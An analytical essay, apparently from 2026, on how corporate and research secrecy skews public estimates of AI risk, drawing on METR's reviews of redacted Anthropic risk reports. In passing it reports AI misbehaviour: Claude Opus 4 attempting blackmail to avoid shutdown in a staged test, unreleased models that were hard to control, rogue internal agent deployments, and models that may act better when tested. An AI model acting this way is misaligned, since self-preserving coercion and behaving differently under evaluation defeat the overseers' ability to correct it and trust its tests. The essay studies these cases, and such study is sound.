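Suppose a researcher started with a 10% chance that AI will match people at most work by some date, and now puts it at 50%. Her odds have risen ninefold, so the weight of her evidence is ln 9, or about 2.2. She adds that 60% of this weight comes from reasons she can't share. A reader who also started at 10%, and who accepts her public reasons but gives the secret ones no credit, would move to 21%. If he gave the secret reasons half credit, he would move to 34%, and if he trusted them completely, he would reach 50%. Without the 60% figure, he couldn't tell how much of her evidence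 he has to take on trust.

He still has to decide how much to trust her, and her estimate of the share may be poor. He might also count the same secret several times if her colleagues report high probabilities because of one idea they have all heard.

Even admitting to a secret can reveal something. A participant in the same discussion recalled that the US had justified the Space Shuttle by promising savings that obviously wouldn't materialise. According to the participant, Soviet planners inferred that it must have a secret use and built a copy to be ready when they learned what it was. Conjecture had a similar worry when it decided to hide its interest in published techniques. But a bare percentage reveals far less to rivals than a spacecraft does, so for most forecasts the proposal would probably do little harm.

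### What became of the hidden research

In December 2020, two years after announcing its nondisclosure policy, MIRI (2020) reported that the private project Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". The team had been looking for a new foundation, other than gradient descent, for AI that people could reliably direct. Developers train today's models by gradient descent, which makes repeated small corrections. Soares didn't know whether to blame the team's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. MIRI also kept most of its other research private by default, and warned that what it did publish was unrepresentative of the whole.

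The failure is evidence that AI is hard to make safe, though probably weak evidence, because ambitious research usually fails. Suppose, for illustration, that a project like this would fail 95% of the time if the safety problem is very hard and 85% of the time if it is manageable. Its failure then has a weight of only 0.1 in favour of the harder view, whereas a success would have had a weight of 1.1 against it. The reason the project failed could be much stronger evidence. A proof that the approach can't work would be more alarming than a finding that the project was badly run. MIRI disclosed the failure without the technical details, so outsiders got the least informative part.

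The outcome in 2020 was also some evidence that MIRI had not been hiding a way to build powerful AI. It was not conclusive, since an idea can be useless for making AI safe and still help someone make it more powerful. But the models that now cause concern came from gradient descent, the approach MIRI was trying to avoid. The hidden results would therefore probably have been little help in predicting how soon those models would arrive, and any bias toward complacency from hiding them was probably small.

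More is known about a separate MIRI project that began in September 2022. Thomas Kwa, one of its junior researchers, described it in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), a dialogue with the forum users Bird Concept and Raemon. Soares advised the group but kept most of his detailed thinking about AI from its members because it was too close to ideas that could advance AI capabilities. By Kwa's account, they needed Soares's approval to share what he did tell them. Soares later said he had left this to the judgement of one member, Vivek Hebbar.

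Whoever had the final say, the rule also suppressed ideas it didn't cover. The project's purpose was to absorb Soares's way of thinking, so members struggled to tell which of their own ideas came from his. They would have needed a long conversation about the origin of each insight before sharing anything, and this discouraged them from sharing at all.

Kwa came to think that the group "should have shared more". Because it had got stuck, he thought its secrets were probably not very dangerous and outside advice would have been more valuable. When members did talk to Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher outside the group, he pointed out so many problems with their work that Kwa would have left the project sooner if he had heard them earlier. Soares had predicted this loss of outside feedback in 2018.

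A member of the group later put rough numbers on the original fear. They estimated perhaps a 15% chance that Soares's way of thinking would be useful to AI developers. If it was, they put the chance of it reaching developers at 15% if the group was careful, and 50% if members talked widely without publishing. The combined risk was therefore about 2% to 7.5%. Earlier, when the methods had looked more promising, the same person would have put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which would have tripled the risk. A year of disappointing results had lowered the estimate, but outsiders who knew only that MIRI was guarding something hadn't seen those results and had no reason to make the same correction, so hiding the failure biased them toward alarm.

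Soares responded that he had only ever thought he might have ideas that could speed up AI. He wrote that this is very different from being confident that any particular idea works, because most ideas don't.

Kwa suggested instead that a group work in public until it starts to produce impressive results, and only then go private. He thought a breakthrough was unlikely to arrive all at once, so the group would have time to switch. The rule fails if Soares was right in 2018 that an innocuous early insight can prove crucial years later, because by then nobody can retract it.

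### The case for secrecy in 2026

The published policies may not describe how either organisation works today. Conjecture planned to review its rules every quarter, and MIRI was already looking for a new strategy at the end of 2020. The argument for secrecy also depends partly on how soon powerful AI arrives. Soares acknowledged that the risk of helping developers mattered less if powerful AI was close, because new theory would have too little time to influence how they built it, so its main value would be in making existing kinds of systems safer. In 2018 he wasn't confident enough of short timelines to rely on this. Short timelines are much easier to believe in now that Claude writes most of the code Anthropic adds to its own codebase, so by his reasoning the case for publishing is stronger.

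AI that writes code may also let people use published ideas sooner, which is a reason for more caution about publishing. This applies mainly to practical methods like those Conjecture listed, such as code that trains networks faster. It applies much less to the half-formed theory that made up most of MIRI's work, so theorists now have less reason to keep quiet than they did in 2018.

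## Companies: publication review, contracts and redaction

MIRI's researchers mostly decided for themselves to keep their work secret. A scientist at an AI company needs the company's permission to publish, and her contract may limit what she can say even after she leaves.

### Publication review

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, which built its reputation on published research, had made publishing harder, citing seven current and former research scientists. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reprints the main passages. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before release, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues to allow publication. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release ideas that competitors could use and results that made its Gemini models look worse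 than other companies' models. A current researcher couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer today, the 2017 design that modern language models are based on, including those of Google's rivals.

DeepMind also blocked some papers on vulnerabilities in rival systems to avoid seeming hostile, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* names OpenAI as one of those rivals. DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research, but acknowledged that its policy had changed. A person close to the company told the *Financial Times* that it doesn't block papers on security flaws, and only gives the other developer time to fix the flaws before publication. If that is right, outsiders still learn about the flaws, but later.

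When a company avoids embarrassing its rivals, neither it nor a rival has a motive to expose a flaw in the rival's model, so both keep it quiet. Because of the embargo, the methods outsiders can read about are at least six months older than the ones in use, which makes the field look less advanced than it is.

Review rules also affect who stays to argue for publication. One scientist told the *Financial Times* that being unable to publish is a "career killer", and some left because of it. According to figures from Zeki, which tracks AI talent, DeepMind used to add roughly 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, and now adds about two (Fortune, 2026). Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have contributed, though rivals' pay offers could explain much of the change. A quarter of the leavers went to Anthropic, so their knowledge reaches a competitor but not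 the public. HR Grapevine (2025) reported that DeepMind can delay such moves by enforcing non-compete clauses of up to 12 months, usually while still paying the person's salary.

Staff at other companies describe milder or less consistent pressure. In *On closed-door AI safety research*, two senior Anthropic researchers say the company is generally willing to publish safety work, and one of them said in 2023 that this was true even when publishing hurt the company commercially. Accounts of OpenAI conflict. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said it publishes most of its work relevant to extinction risk, but warned that he may be unusually good at ignoring pushback. Steven Adler, who has left, said he met resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher found it much harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution.

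A company that publishes only the safety problems it has solved could badly mislead readers. Suppose it finds ten problems and solves four. Every problem in its papers then comes with a fix, and readers may conclude that the company can solve whatever it finds.

Much safety work stays unpublished for more ordinary reasons. Papers take time to write, and a series of small engineering improvements to a safeguard may not seem worth one. Leaving these improvements out probably makes AI look slightly harder to control than it is. The same essay also mentions a stranger reason for secrecy. Models train on text from the internet, and they might learn to misbehave from descriptions of misbehaving AI. A company that acted on this worry would withhold its most alarming research, even if it had no interest in protecting its image.

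### What staff may say

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

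OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said the provision should never have been in its documents and he hadn't known about it. Piper then published company documents that contained such provisions and bore Altman's signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their vested equity and released them from their promise not to criticise it, except where the company had made the same promise to them.

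Before this, few people who left OpenAI had complained about its safety practices, but that was no reason for outsiders to feel reassured, because the contract could have kept people just as quiet at a reckless company. The contract was itself secret, so outsiders didn't know they needed to allow for it.

A month later, current and former staff of OpenAI and DeepMind published an open letter asking companies to let people raise concerns about risk in public. *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction* (Robson, 2024) reported that the signatories said AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well the protections work and how likely various harms are. The signatories didn't think companies would share it voluntarily, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*. The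 letter is good evidence that hidden information exists, but much weaker evidence of what that information shows, since the signatories couldn't disclose it.

DeepMind's British contracts had a similar clause, which became public more than two years after OpenAI's. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left in October 2026 over Google's military work and told the BBC that her contract barred her for life from criticising Google. Her colleagues checked their contracts and found the same clause. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) summarises the *Washington Post* report on the dispute that followed. A Google executive told staff that the company doesn't apply the restriction to former employees, and Google removed it from new contracts. It didn't change existing contracts, and nobody outside the company knows how many people they cover.

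A Google spokesperson told the *Post* that the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. British law protects some whistleblowers whatever their contracts say, but an employee has to be fairly sure of her legal position before she relies on that protection. One person quoted in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) thought that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose must be intimidation.

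Contract clauses that restrict criticism of a company but not praise mostly bias the public record toward complacency. But they would also silence a former employee who thinks her company exaggerates the dangers of its models to impress investors. There are probably fewer people like her than people who leave because they are frightened, but nobody has counted either group.

Companies also control what their official representatives say. In September 2026 a former DeepMind spokesperson alleged that the company had banned discussion of extinction risk. Any such ban was incomplete. Lila Ibrahim, now DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed a 2023 statement on reducing the risk of extinction from AI, as Fortune (2026) noted. In April 2025 DeepMind published a 145-page paper on the safety of human-level AI that discussed existential risk, although Fortune (2025) observed that the paper didn't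 explain how AI might cause human extinction. The company could easily have restricted its press officers despite the statement and the paper, and such a rule would still have mattered because far more people read the news than read technical papers.

Dex Hunter-Torricke, who helped DeepMind with its public messaging after the release of ChatGPT, admitted more generally to TIME that he "only told half the story." He left in 2025 to campaign for restraints on the industry, so he now has reason to emphasize what he left out.

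Even open critics withhold material. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, which explains a resignation over a deal with the Pentagon, omits some supporting material out of respect for private communications. Such omissions can happen without a contract, so changing the contracts wouldn't end them.

### Models that outsiders can't test

Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer invites them. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. These models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

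This seems to conflict with Anthropic's August risk report, in which the unreleased Model 2 was only about a month ahead of the public models on a broad index. But the report covered mid-July, and the companies may have built much stronger models by November. Employees may also be thinking of particular abilities whose gains are hidden in a broad average. Axios didn't publish scores, so outsiders can't tell how large the lead is.

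The direction of the bias is clearer than its size. Outsiders who judge AI by the public models underestimate what it can do. They may also think it better behaved than it is, because a company that refuses to release models it can't control releases only the ones it can. Axios reported that company staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If companies did that, progress would appear to level off in tests of public models even if it were continuing or speeding up internally. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

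California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But the law exempts those summaries from public records requests.

### Late reports and redacted ones

Before laws required safety reporting, companies promised it voluntarily and had a lot of freedom to decide when a promise applied. At a summit in 2024, Google and others promised to publish their models' capabilities and risk assessments. Google called the early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro a "preview" and took three weeks to publish a six-page description of it. Sixty British lawmakers signed a letter of protest (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They wanted Google to count a model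 as deployed once the public can use it. DeepMind answered that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model. The company's reasoning models outperformed GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, so the omission probably hid little about the worst risks. But OpenAI itself decided which of its models needed a report.

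SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk. They may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe in the published version what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

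The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires them to disclose more to the regulator than to the public. Companies that sign give the EU's AI Office their full model reports, except for redactions that national security laws require. They have to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards, along with "sensitive commercial information", a looser category than trade secrets. The code doesn't require them to mark what they removed from the public summary.

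Californian readers can therefore see roughly where the gaps are, while European readers have to trust the AI Office to object to misleading summaries. Neither set of rules lets a company remove information just because it is embarrassing. But a detailed account of a failure usually reveals how the system works, so a company can often find a legitimate reason to cut the most informative part.

A trade-secret exception also removes more as the secrets become more valuable, as with the details that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

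### Alarming results that companies publish

In 2025, Anthropic published experiments in which its own model attempted blackmail, which a company that only wanted to look safe would be unlikely to do. Anthropic gave models control of email at a fictional company, where they learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs.

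A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team later told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the purpose was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about the risk (reprinted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic had also disclosed that it repeatedly revised the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely, and that it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

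How researchers design a test affects the weight of its result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers who keep revising a scenario will get a model to blackmail someone 95% of the time if AI risk is high and 80% of the time if it is low. Their success then has a weight of only 0.17. If an unrevised scenario would produce blackmail 30% of the time when risk is high and 5% when it is low, the weight of that result would be 1.8, about ten times as much. Readers who see the 96% figure without learning how the team arrived at it will probably be too alarmed. The experiment usefully shows that the model can resort to blackmail, but it is poor evidence of how often a model would do so unprompted.

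Some critics think companies spread fear deliberately. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that talk of future catastrophe distracts politicians from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and lets companies claim that only they can control what they are building. The article contrasts this with the nuclear industry, which has always played down the risk of an accident.

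The charge became prominent in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a disastrous gaffe or "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing.

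Marketing is a poor explanation for that post. Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which is unlikely to attract investors. Axios pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has given odds of 10% to 20%. Hinton left Google in 2023 and has no model to sell. Companies that wanted to frighten lawmakers would also undermine their own lobbyists, who often oppose regulation.

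The critics have a better case against vague warnings. A company that says "Our next model could change the world, for better or worse" sounds important and loses nothing, while one that admits "Our filters were off" just looks careless. So commercial motives probably lead companies to say too much about future danger in general terms and too little about the details of present failures.

Anthropic disclosed a present failure in its biological-weapons filters and published details beyond the headline number. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to the unfiltered models, and that the setting that disabled the filters also switched off the logging that reviewers relied on. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything these people had written, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest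 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clear misuse.

A reader who knows only that 133 million exchanges went unfiltered will be more worried than one who also knows what the search found. But Anthropic also concluded that other problems of this kind were now more likely to exist without its knowledge. It went back to its February report and raised its rating of the risk its models had posed then from "very low" to "low".

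The same document may even have overstated the risk in one place. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models to "low" because recent incidents had left it less certain, though it said its own arguments probably still supported "very low". The Claude model that reviewed the report wrote that senior people had argued on both sides.

Companies also withhold reassuring details of their safeguards, either because publishing them would help someone evade the safeguards or because rivals could use the information. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, who interviewed people at self-driving car companies about why they don't share crash data. Interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, and one called the data "the new gold". At least some AI companies probably feel the same way about techniques that make their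 models more reliable.

### Training compute, a secret with no obvious direction

AI companies also keep secrets that are neither good nor bad news in themselves. They rarely say how much computing power they use to train a model, so outsiders estimate it. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed more than extra computing power to recent growth in what models can do.

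A standard way to separate the two is

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute is how much computing power someone would need to get the same performance with the old methods. Suppose that a new model has 100 times the effective compute of an old one. Outsiders think that its developer used 20 times as much training compute, so they credit algorithms with a factor of 5. In fact the developer used only 5 times as much, and algorithms contributed a factor of 20. (If outsiders had overestimated both models by the same proportion, the errors would cancel and they would have the right split.)

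Both versions describe the same past growth and give the same forecast if nothing changes, but their forecasts differ if one of the two inputs slows down. The table shows growth in effective compute over the next period, where a slowdown reduces an input's growth factor to its square root, for instance from 20 to about 4.5.

| What happens next | Outsiders' forecast | Forecast with the true split |
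|---|---|---|
| Both inputs keep growing as before | 100 times | 100 times |
| A chip shortage slows training compute | 22 times | 45 times |
| New ideas become scarce and efficiency slows | 45 times | 22 times |

If chips were scarce, the secret would have led outsiders to expect too little progress and become complacent. If ideas were scarce, it would have led them to expect too much and become overly alarmed.

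Complacency seems the more likely result. AI does a growing share of the research that produces better algorithms, which makes a shortage of ideas less likely. People who doubt that progress will continue often point to limits on chips and electricity. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If so, a chip shortage would also slow the search for better algorithms, and outsiders' forecasts would be less wrong than the table suggests.

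The number of groups that could build a dangerous model also depends on the split. If efficient methods leak, more groups can afford to train one than the old estimates implied. While the methods stay secret, a rich newcomer who only buys chips will get less for the money than outsiders expect.

Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26. If Anthropic counts operations as the law does, the duty to publish a report with each new frontier model didn't cover most of its releases that year. Lawmakers chose a compute threshold as a rough measure of how dangerous a model might be, and secrecy about compute made it hard for them to judge how accurate that measure was.

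### The direction of each effect

The entries below differ greatly in importance. Secrecy about unreleased models probably matters most, because it affects estimates of how capable AI is and how fast it is improving.

| What companies withhold | Likely effect on the public record |
|---|---|
| New training methods | Complacency: the field looks less advanced than it is |
| Results in which their own model does worse than a rival's | Complacency if the model is less safe, alarm if it is less capable |
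| Security flaws in rivals' models | Complacency |
| Safety problems without a solution | Complacency |
| Criticism from current and former staff | Mostly complacency, but alarm where the critic thinks the company exaggerates the danger |
| Models stronger than the public ones | Complacency |
| How safeguards work | Alarm if they work well, complacency if they have serious gaps |
| Routine safety improvements that nobody writes up | Alarm, probably slight |
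| Versions of a staged test in which the model behaved well | Alarm |
| Training compute | Unclear, but probably complacency |

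## What outside reviewers found in the unpublished versions

Someone who has read both the public and private versions of a document knows what the company hid and doesn't have to infer it from the company's motives. METR has read both versions several times since October 2025, mostly at Anthropic. Each time, it said whether it agreed with the company about the risk and, usually, whether the hidden material had mattered.

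These reviews come close to measuring the bias directly. Ideally, a reviewer would record one estimate of the risk after reading the public text and a second after reading the private text. If her estimate rose from 2% to 4%, the redactions would have removed evidence with a net weight of about 0.7 toward high risk. METR has never published such a pair of estimates, so its reviews mostly show the direction of a shift, and only the last one gives much idea of the size.

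### The first three reviews

The first review covered Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage, meaning harm that a model does on its own initiative. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low, though not negligible, for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared drafts both with and without the redactions. METR could therefore see what would be withheld from readers, and it found the redactions justified on balance. It also admitted that its practices at the time would not have been robust to a developer trying to game the review, so its finding depends on Anthropic having been candid.

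In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR 2026). Anthropic gave METR five passages it had cut from the public text and a draft of its internal critique of the report, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It worried most that Opus 4.6 might recognise when Anthropic was testing it and behave better than usual. It had also noticed some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed.

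METR's summary doesn't trace any of these reservations to the five missing passages. METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been on sale for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer can't get that reassurance about a model the company hasn't released.

The May 2026 review was much more critical. It covered the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report, where the company argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The argument relied on a survey of Anthropic's staff about their use of the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the level of risk because it had a small sample, coarse questions and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

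METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had only the report to go on. It agreed only because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

Anthropic had marked no redactions in that part of the report for METR to comment on. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the argument relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had only summarised, including the survey, internal tests of the model's research ability, and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR had seen some of the underlying material through other work with the company, but didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave the underlying material out.

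The number of visible redactions is a poor guide to how much a reader is missing. Anthropic cut five passages from the March document, with no obvious effect on METR's conclusion. It marked no cuts in the section METR reviewed in May, but readers of that section had to accept the company's summary of most of the important evidence.

METR made another complaint in May that later proved important. Anthropic had focused on whether AI could fully automate research, and METR thought this overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research well before then.

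### Four companies, and then a closer look at one

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is the only one of these reviews that covers companies other than Anthropic. METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between February 16 and March 16, 2026. The assessment concerned rogue deployments, in which agents operate inside a company without its permission. For all four companies, METR stated that redacted information hadn't mattered to its conclusions except where it said so.

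That is moderately reassuring about Google, Meta and OpenAI, for which there is no comparable evidence. But the statement covers only information that METR knew about and couldn't print, so it leaves out anything a company never showed METR.

The first clear sign of hidden bad news came on October 20, 2026, in a review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes. It assessed what Anthropic's August report said about misaligned models. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much damage. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

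The public version leaves out some examples that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker to the outside reviewers than the public evidence did. Anthropic had already admitted publicly that its monitoring misses some activity, so readers knew it had gaps but would still have underestimated them.

The overall conclusion didn't change, because it rested on the limits of the models' capabilities, but those limits are shrinking. If the next few generations of models become capable enough to do serious damage, Anthropic will have to rely on its monitoring and training instead, and the omitted examples were about monitoring. The omission therefore matters more to a forecast of the risk in 2027 than to an assessment of the risk in July 2026.

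### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In its next, much deeper investigation, METR had staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year of one person's work in total. The METR staff held about 15 interviews and went through internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and use of AI.

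Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though METR got more access than it had expected, according to Brinsa. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance. It had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

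Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified, easily graded tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said that a rate of 1.3 times or 3 times the old one wouldn't have surprised it.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR put released and unreleased models on the same timeline by dating each unreleased model from the day most of Anthropic's employees could use it. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

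The interval is too narrow because it accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score, not for uncertainty about which models belong in the comparison or how task difficulty is distributed. Under other assumptions, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1, barely an acceleration, to 2.9, and METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

Including models from all developers brought the figure down to 1.4. One explanation is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier rate of progress, in which case some of the apparent speed-up isn't real. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The index alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

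Readers have also fitted different trends to the published data. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph without Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models and found that a one-off jump when Claude Mythos arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fitted quite well. dprkay agreed that METR had ruled out a jump with no acceleration, but extrapolating from 1.63 instead of 1.9 gives slower future progress.

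METR also had to work out what was causing the speed-up. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but its subjective estimate was that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

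In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate is accurate, research may speed up by less, because an experiment that takes an hour to set up may still have to wait for a long training run, and most ideas don't work.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, which acknowledged that AI might already have more than doubled the speed of the company's research. The public version said only "not yet by a factor of 2". The day the public version came out, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast.

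Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 would be trivial if Anthropic hadn't made a doubling its early-warning threshold. Because it had, readers most needed to know how likely it was that the company had already crossed the line. Suppose someone took the public sentence to leave a 10% chance of this, and would have put it at 35% after reading the private one. The missing words would have multiplied her odds by nearly five, which is a weight of about 1.6. (These percentages are invented, and a more suspicious reader would have moved less.)

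The public text also left out Anthropic's belief that its central estimate, just under 2, was probably too high, which would have reassured people. On balance, though, the private version is more worrying. After reading it, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July 15, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

Anthropic's statement was about how much AI speeds up research, whereas the index tracks how fast the models improve, for whatever reason. METR's figure of 1.9 for October therefore doesn't settle the matter in Anthropic's favour, even though it was still below 2.

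If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the rate of improvement to about 1.7. But models also improve because developers use more computing power, and that part of the growth hadn't sped up. If better algorithms had supplied three quarters of the earlier growth, they would have to arrive 1.96 times as fast to bring the total to 1.7. If they had supplied half, they would have to arrive 2.4 times as fast. On these rough assumptions, AI had sped up Anthropic's research by about the threshold factor of two or more by October. Small changes to the inputs would move the answer above or below two, so the August claim of "less than two" was surprisingly confident.

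### What METR could not print

METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said the table and notes elsewhere in the text together cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some gaps were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

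A passage that Mowshowitz quotes lists the kinds of evidence METR had. They include metrics from pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, and from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for succeeding at tasks. METR also saw how much compute went into each kind of training, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. The public version includes benchmark scores for unreleased models but omits the analysis of bottlenecks.

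We can roughly estimate how much each layer of secrecy hides about the pace of progress. Adding scores from the newest unreleased models, which Anthropic let METR publish, raised the index's estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR's overall judgement, which also drew on the evidence that remains secret, was around 2. If those figures are comparable, the redacted material hardly changed the central estimate, and an outsider who relies on 1.9 isn't far wrong.

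The redactions probably matter more for explaining why the index is rising faster. Outsiders can see that it is, but they can't check most of the evidence on how much of this is due to AI, or on whether anything will soon slow it down. They need that evidence to judge whether the acceleration will feed on itself. If hiring caused most of it, progress should level off when Anthropic runs out of people to hire, whereas if AI did, better models will probably speed up research further. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

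Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That is a natural reading, since the benchmark data alone is compatible with almost no acceleration, and METR also based its judgement on evidence the public can't see. But METR called its estimate highly uncertain. Much of the hidden evidence was also open to several interpretations, so it could be much weaker than the amount of it suggests.

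### Counting the shifts

The table below sorts the reviews by the effect that unpublished material had on METR's views.

| Review | What METR saw that the public could not | Anthropic's or other companies' control | Effect of the hidden material |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, pilot sabotage report | The full draft | Anthropic redacted its own report | No change reported |
| March 2026, Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Five cut passages and an internal critique | Anthropic redacted its own report | No change apparent |
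| May 2026, automated research | Some of the evidence behind Anthropic's summaries | Anthropic chose what to summarise | No clear change, though METR found the published argument inadequate |
| 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* | Internal information from four companies | Companies could withhold information from publication | No change, except where noted |
| October 20, 2026, misaligned models | Examples missing from the public version | Anthropic could veto the review | More concern about monitoring |
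| November 5, 2026, automated research | The private August report | Anthropic could redact METR's text | More concern that the models had crossed the threshold |
| November 5, 2026, speed of research | Eleven weeks of data and interviews | Anthropic could redact METR's text, and cut most of the best evidence | More concern about the pace |

Three reviews moved toward more concern, four showed no clear change, and none moved toward less. Two of the first three, both published on November 5, drew on the same visit and much of the same data, so they should count as one. That leaves two separate shifts toward more concern.

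Two shifts are a very small sample. If hidden material were equally likely to push a reviewer in either direction, both shifts would be toward concern 25% of the time. If the public record were biased toward complacency and 80% of such shifts were toward concern, both would be toward concern 64% of the time. The two shifts therefore favour a record biased in this way over an unbiased one by a factor of about 2.6, a weight of 0.9.

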